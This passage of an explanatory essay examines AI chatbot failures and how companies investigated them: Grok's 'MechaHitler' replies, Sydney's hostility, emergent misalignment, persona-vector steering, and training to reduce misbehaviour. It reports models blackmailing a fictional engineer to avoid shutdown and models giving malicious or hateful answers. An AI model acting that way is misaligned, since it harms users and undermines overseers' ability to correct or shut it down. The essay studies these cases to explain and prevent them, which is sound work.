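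The company did not explain who made the change or how they avoided the review. Grok generated a reply blaming "some rogue employee", but that reply is no better as evidence than its apologies. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also attributed an incident in February to an unauthorised change. An employee may have misbehaved both times, but the second incident suggests that xAI had not properly fixed its controls after the first.

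In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of Grok, which had restored old instructions for interpreting people's posts. The update ran for 16 hours.

To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes, and identified three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt. This explanation was much more specific than the one in May, although the statement did not include the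 ablation results.

However, xAI also wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech. Ablations can't establish that, because they can show that the bad replies wouldn't have occurred without these lines, but not that the lines were enough to cause them. None of the three lines mentions Hitler, and someone who tries to be blunt and engaging doesn't normally start praising him. xAI could have tested its claim by giving the same lines and posts to several other models. If they had all praised Hitler too, xAI's model would not have been to blame. If only Grok had done so, xAI's training would probably have been part of the cause.

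In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a PolitiFact fact-check, Czopek (2025) concludes that Grok's training likely played a role. Czopek also reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions only days earlier, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This change was deliberate, unlike the accidental return of old code.

Elon Musk had offered a different explanation on 9 July, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". This puts some of the blame on users and some on how xAI trained the model. It doesn't explain the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, Grok sometimes posted without such prompting.

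### What caused Sydney's behaviour

Microsoft and OpenAI never published an account of Sydney as detailed as OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, so outsiders can only compare explanations. Microsoft had attributed Sydney's behavior to long conversations and the user's tone, while some observers suspected the fine-tuning. Others thought the name Sydney and the user's questions had led the model to continue a familiar story about a moody AI. Bing could also search the web, so articles about its earlier outbursts could influence its replies.

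Several of these explanations could be true at once, but Microsoft could have tested them separately. If the main cause was conversation length, short conversations should have gone well. If it was poor fine-tuning, a better-trained version should have stayed polite for two hours. Microsoft could also have removed the persona from the system prompt or switched off search.

The limit of five messages per conversation made exchanges like Kevin Roose's impossible. It couldn't prevent mistakes like the invented Gap figure, which didn't depend on a long conversation. It also left the model unchanged and only gave users less opportunity to draw out hostile replies. Microsoft began to relax the limit within days.

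Later research suggests that what users write may matter more than how long they talk. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three openly available models drift from their usual helpful persona. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in how far the next reply strayed. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature caused drift, while coding questions mostly did not.

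Roose had asked Sydney about its "shadow self", which is a question about its own nature. Lu and colleagues did not study Sydney, and they mostly used other AI models to play the users, so their findings are only suggestive here. But if Sydney worked in a similar way, the session limit helped mainly because fewer people reach such questions within five messages.

### Measuring a tendency inside a model

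The best reason to examine the model is that a tendency from training can recur in every product built on it. If a hundred companies use a model that flatters people, it is better for the developer to correct the model than for each company to add a warning to its system prompt.

In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, a method for measuring such tendencies. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers instructed a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. They calculated the difference between the average activations:

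v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

where h is the list of activations and v is a direction that corresponds to the trait. A developer can measure how far a conversation, or a new version of the model, has moved in that direction. It can then reduce the trait by subtracting some of v from the activations, or look for training data that would increase it.

Lu and colleagues used a similar method to map whole characters. They had the three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and looked for the direction in which the activations varied most. This direction was nearly the same in all three models, with the default assistant at one end and fantastical characters at the other. Comparing the default assistant with the average role gave a closely related direction, which they call the Assistant Axis.

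They then prevented the activations from moving too far from the assistant. If v is this axis, scaled to a length of 1, and p is the position of h along it, they applied the rule

h ← h − v × min(p − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest position they allowed. Suppose that τ is 4. When p is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. When p is 1, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v to the activations and moves p back up to 4.

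Lu and colleagues tested this with prompts that told the models to play characters likely to give harmful answers. Without the cap, these prompts produced harmful replies between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent in the two models they tested it on, though many remained. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of ability.

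In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI report that training GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance led it to give malicious answers on other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, for example, it suggested robbing a bank. They compared the model's activations before and after such training and found a pattern they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them.

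The pattern also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the usual test still found no malicious answers. Repairing a model that had begun giving malicious answers after training on insecure code took only 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the rate of such answers to 0.1 per cent.

A deployer could accidentally cause this kind of failure by fine-tuning a model on its own files. But it usually can't check for the toxic persona, because developers of closed models don't give customers access to the activations. Often, then, only the developer can act on a diagnosis that the fault is in the model. Wang and colleagues also knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for. Finding an unknown problem after months of training would be harder.

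### Fixing the offence or the cause

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic tried treating the blackmail as the model's offence and training the model not to commit it, but found that this didn't work very well.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company looked for the cause in its Claude 4 models. Training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. The safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model was an agent that could act on its own. They believe that in this unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned from its original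 training text, including science fiction about AI.

Their first repair used about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to the tests, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. A set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well, although it was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like examples.

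Training on situations that resemble the test can also hide a problem. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. In less similar situations, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. If Anthropic had wanted only to stop the blackmail, it might have considered the problem solved.

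Ars Technica reported the findings under the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The headline was fair to Anthropic's publicity, which attributed the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. But Anthropic, not science fiction writers, chose the training text and decided how much of the safety training should involve agents. Kutasov and colleagues are more open about the gap in that training than the headline suggests.

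### Whether stories about bad AI make AI worse

If models pick up bad behavior from stories about bad AI, calling a chatbot a villain could make later models trained on that text more likely to act like one. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misalignment" means a tendency to act against what people intended.

Stories about a chatbot can affect its behavior without further training if it reads them online. A week after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", xAI explained that when people asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it had searched the web and picked up a joke about the incident. xAI's fix, reproduced in Willison (2025), was an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity.

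To test the effect of training, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built four versions of a small language model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus computer-generated documents, such as imitation news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. An AI in a risky situation did the wrong thing in one model's documents and the right thing in the other's.

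The models then answered 4,174 questions with two options each. One question was whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option.

| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
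| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad AI had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others. Even the worst of the four models picked the bad option only about half the time, as it would by guessing. The documents about good AI had a much larger effect. Filtering also helped, but it removed nearly all discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show that stories about AI villains in particular did the harm.

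Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. With a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AI picked the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary model. Perhaps a behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has already learned to recognise it.

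The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, which is very different from acting as an agent with access to someone's email. Training was also too expensive to repeat with different random starting points, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tried about 230,000 documents of each kind on a more capable model, similar to its o4-mini. The documents still had a small effect on the multiple-choice answers after the models were trained further on maths and coding problems. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as one trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference on average. It had left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, and tested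 only this one collection.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of the principles Claude should follow and stories about admirable AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment, the benefits of the documents about Claude's principles lasted through further safety training. These documents may have worked better because they explained the reasons for good behaviour at length.

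The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a stake in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI deceives its makers. The question about designing a successor comes from that scenario. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies to critics who think the group shouldn't publish such things. The group argues that later training influences a model much more than stories do, that one more story makes very little difference, and that developers can filter stories out if they do turn out to matter. An expert whom the group consulted was more worried about texts that name a particular model, as news about Grok does, because a later model might identify with that model.

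These experiments give journalists little reason to keep quiet about chatbot failures. The documents about bad AI did little harm, and developers decide what goes into the training data. A reporter should still prefer "xAI restored old instructions and Grok praised Hitler" to "Grok became a Nazi", because the first is more accurate. It might also be better training data, but none of the experiments compared the two kinds of report.

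### Investigating without blame

Aviation investigators have long tried to find the causes of accidents without assigning blame. Under international rules, their purpose is to prevent future accidents, and courts deal with liability separately. In the United States, lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for reporting mistakes, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

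The main benefit of not blaming people is that they are more willing to talk. A pilot who expects punishment may hide the fact that he misread a display, and then nobody improves the display. An AI company needs the same openness from its testers. OpenAI's testers had only a vague feeling that the GPT-4o update was off, and people are more likely to mention such a feeling if they won't be blamed for a false alarm.

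Investigators can avoid blaming people without blaming the machine instead. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software was a cause, but investigators also asked why Boeing had let it rely on a single sensor and what the company had assumed about how pilots would react. Investigators who find that a model's training caused a failure should ask similar questions about its developer.

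Critics object that investigations of this kind can shield managers. If a report attributes an accident to a dozen contributing factors and a poor safety culture, no individual has to answer for approving the design. After the 737 MAX crashes, American prosecutors charged Boeing and one of its technical pilots, but no senior executives. A jury acquitted the pilot. The accident reports had described Boeing's design choices in detail, so they were not the reason executives avoided charges.

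Many safety experts favour a compromise called *just culture*, which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless. It would probably protect a manager who released a chatbot update despite a few testers' vague doubts, but it would not protect one who hid a failed safety test.

The objection is stronger for AI companies because they usually investigate themselves. OpenAI and xAI each decided what to examine and what to publish, and neither named the people who had made the decisions. Withholding a junior employee's name is reasonable, but VentureBeat pointed out that xAI also didn't give details of what changed in the prompt or how the change got past the review. An independent investigator could have published those details without identifying anyone.

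Admitting a mistake can also cost a company money in court. American courts often accept a company's own statements about what went wrong as evidence of carelessness, though they generally don't accept later repairs for that purpose. The families suing over GPT-4o may want to quote OpenAI's admission that releasing the April update was the wrong call. The update can't explain Adam Raine's conversations, because he died about two weeks before its release, but the admission is evidence of how the company weighed warnings against popularity.

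A company that worries about lawsuits may therefore publish less after its next failure. Legislators could keep AI post-mortems out of court, as they do with the safety board's reports, but this would be fair only if independent investigators wrote them. Otherwise, a company could put its most damaging admissions in a post-mortem to stop the people it had harmed from using them in court.
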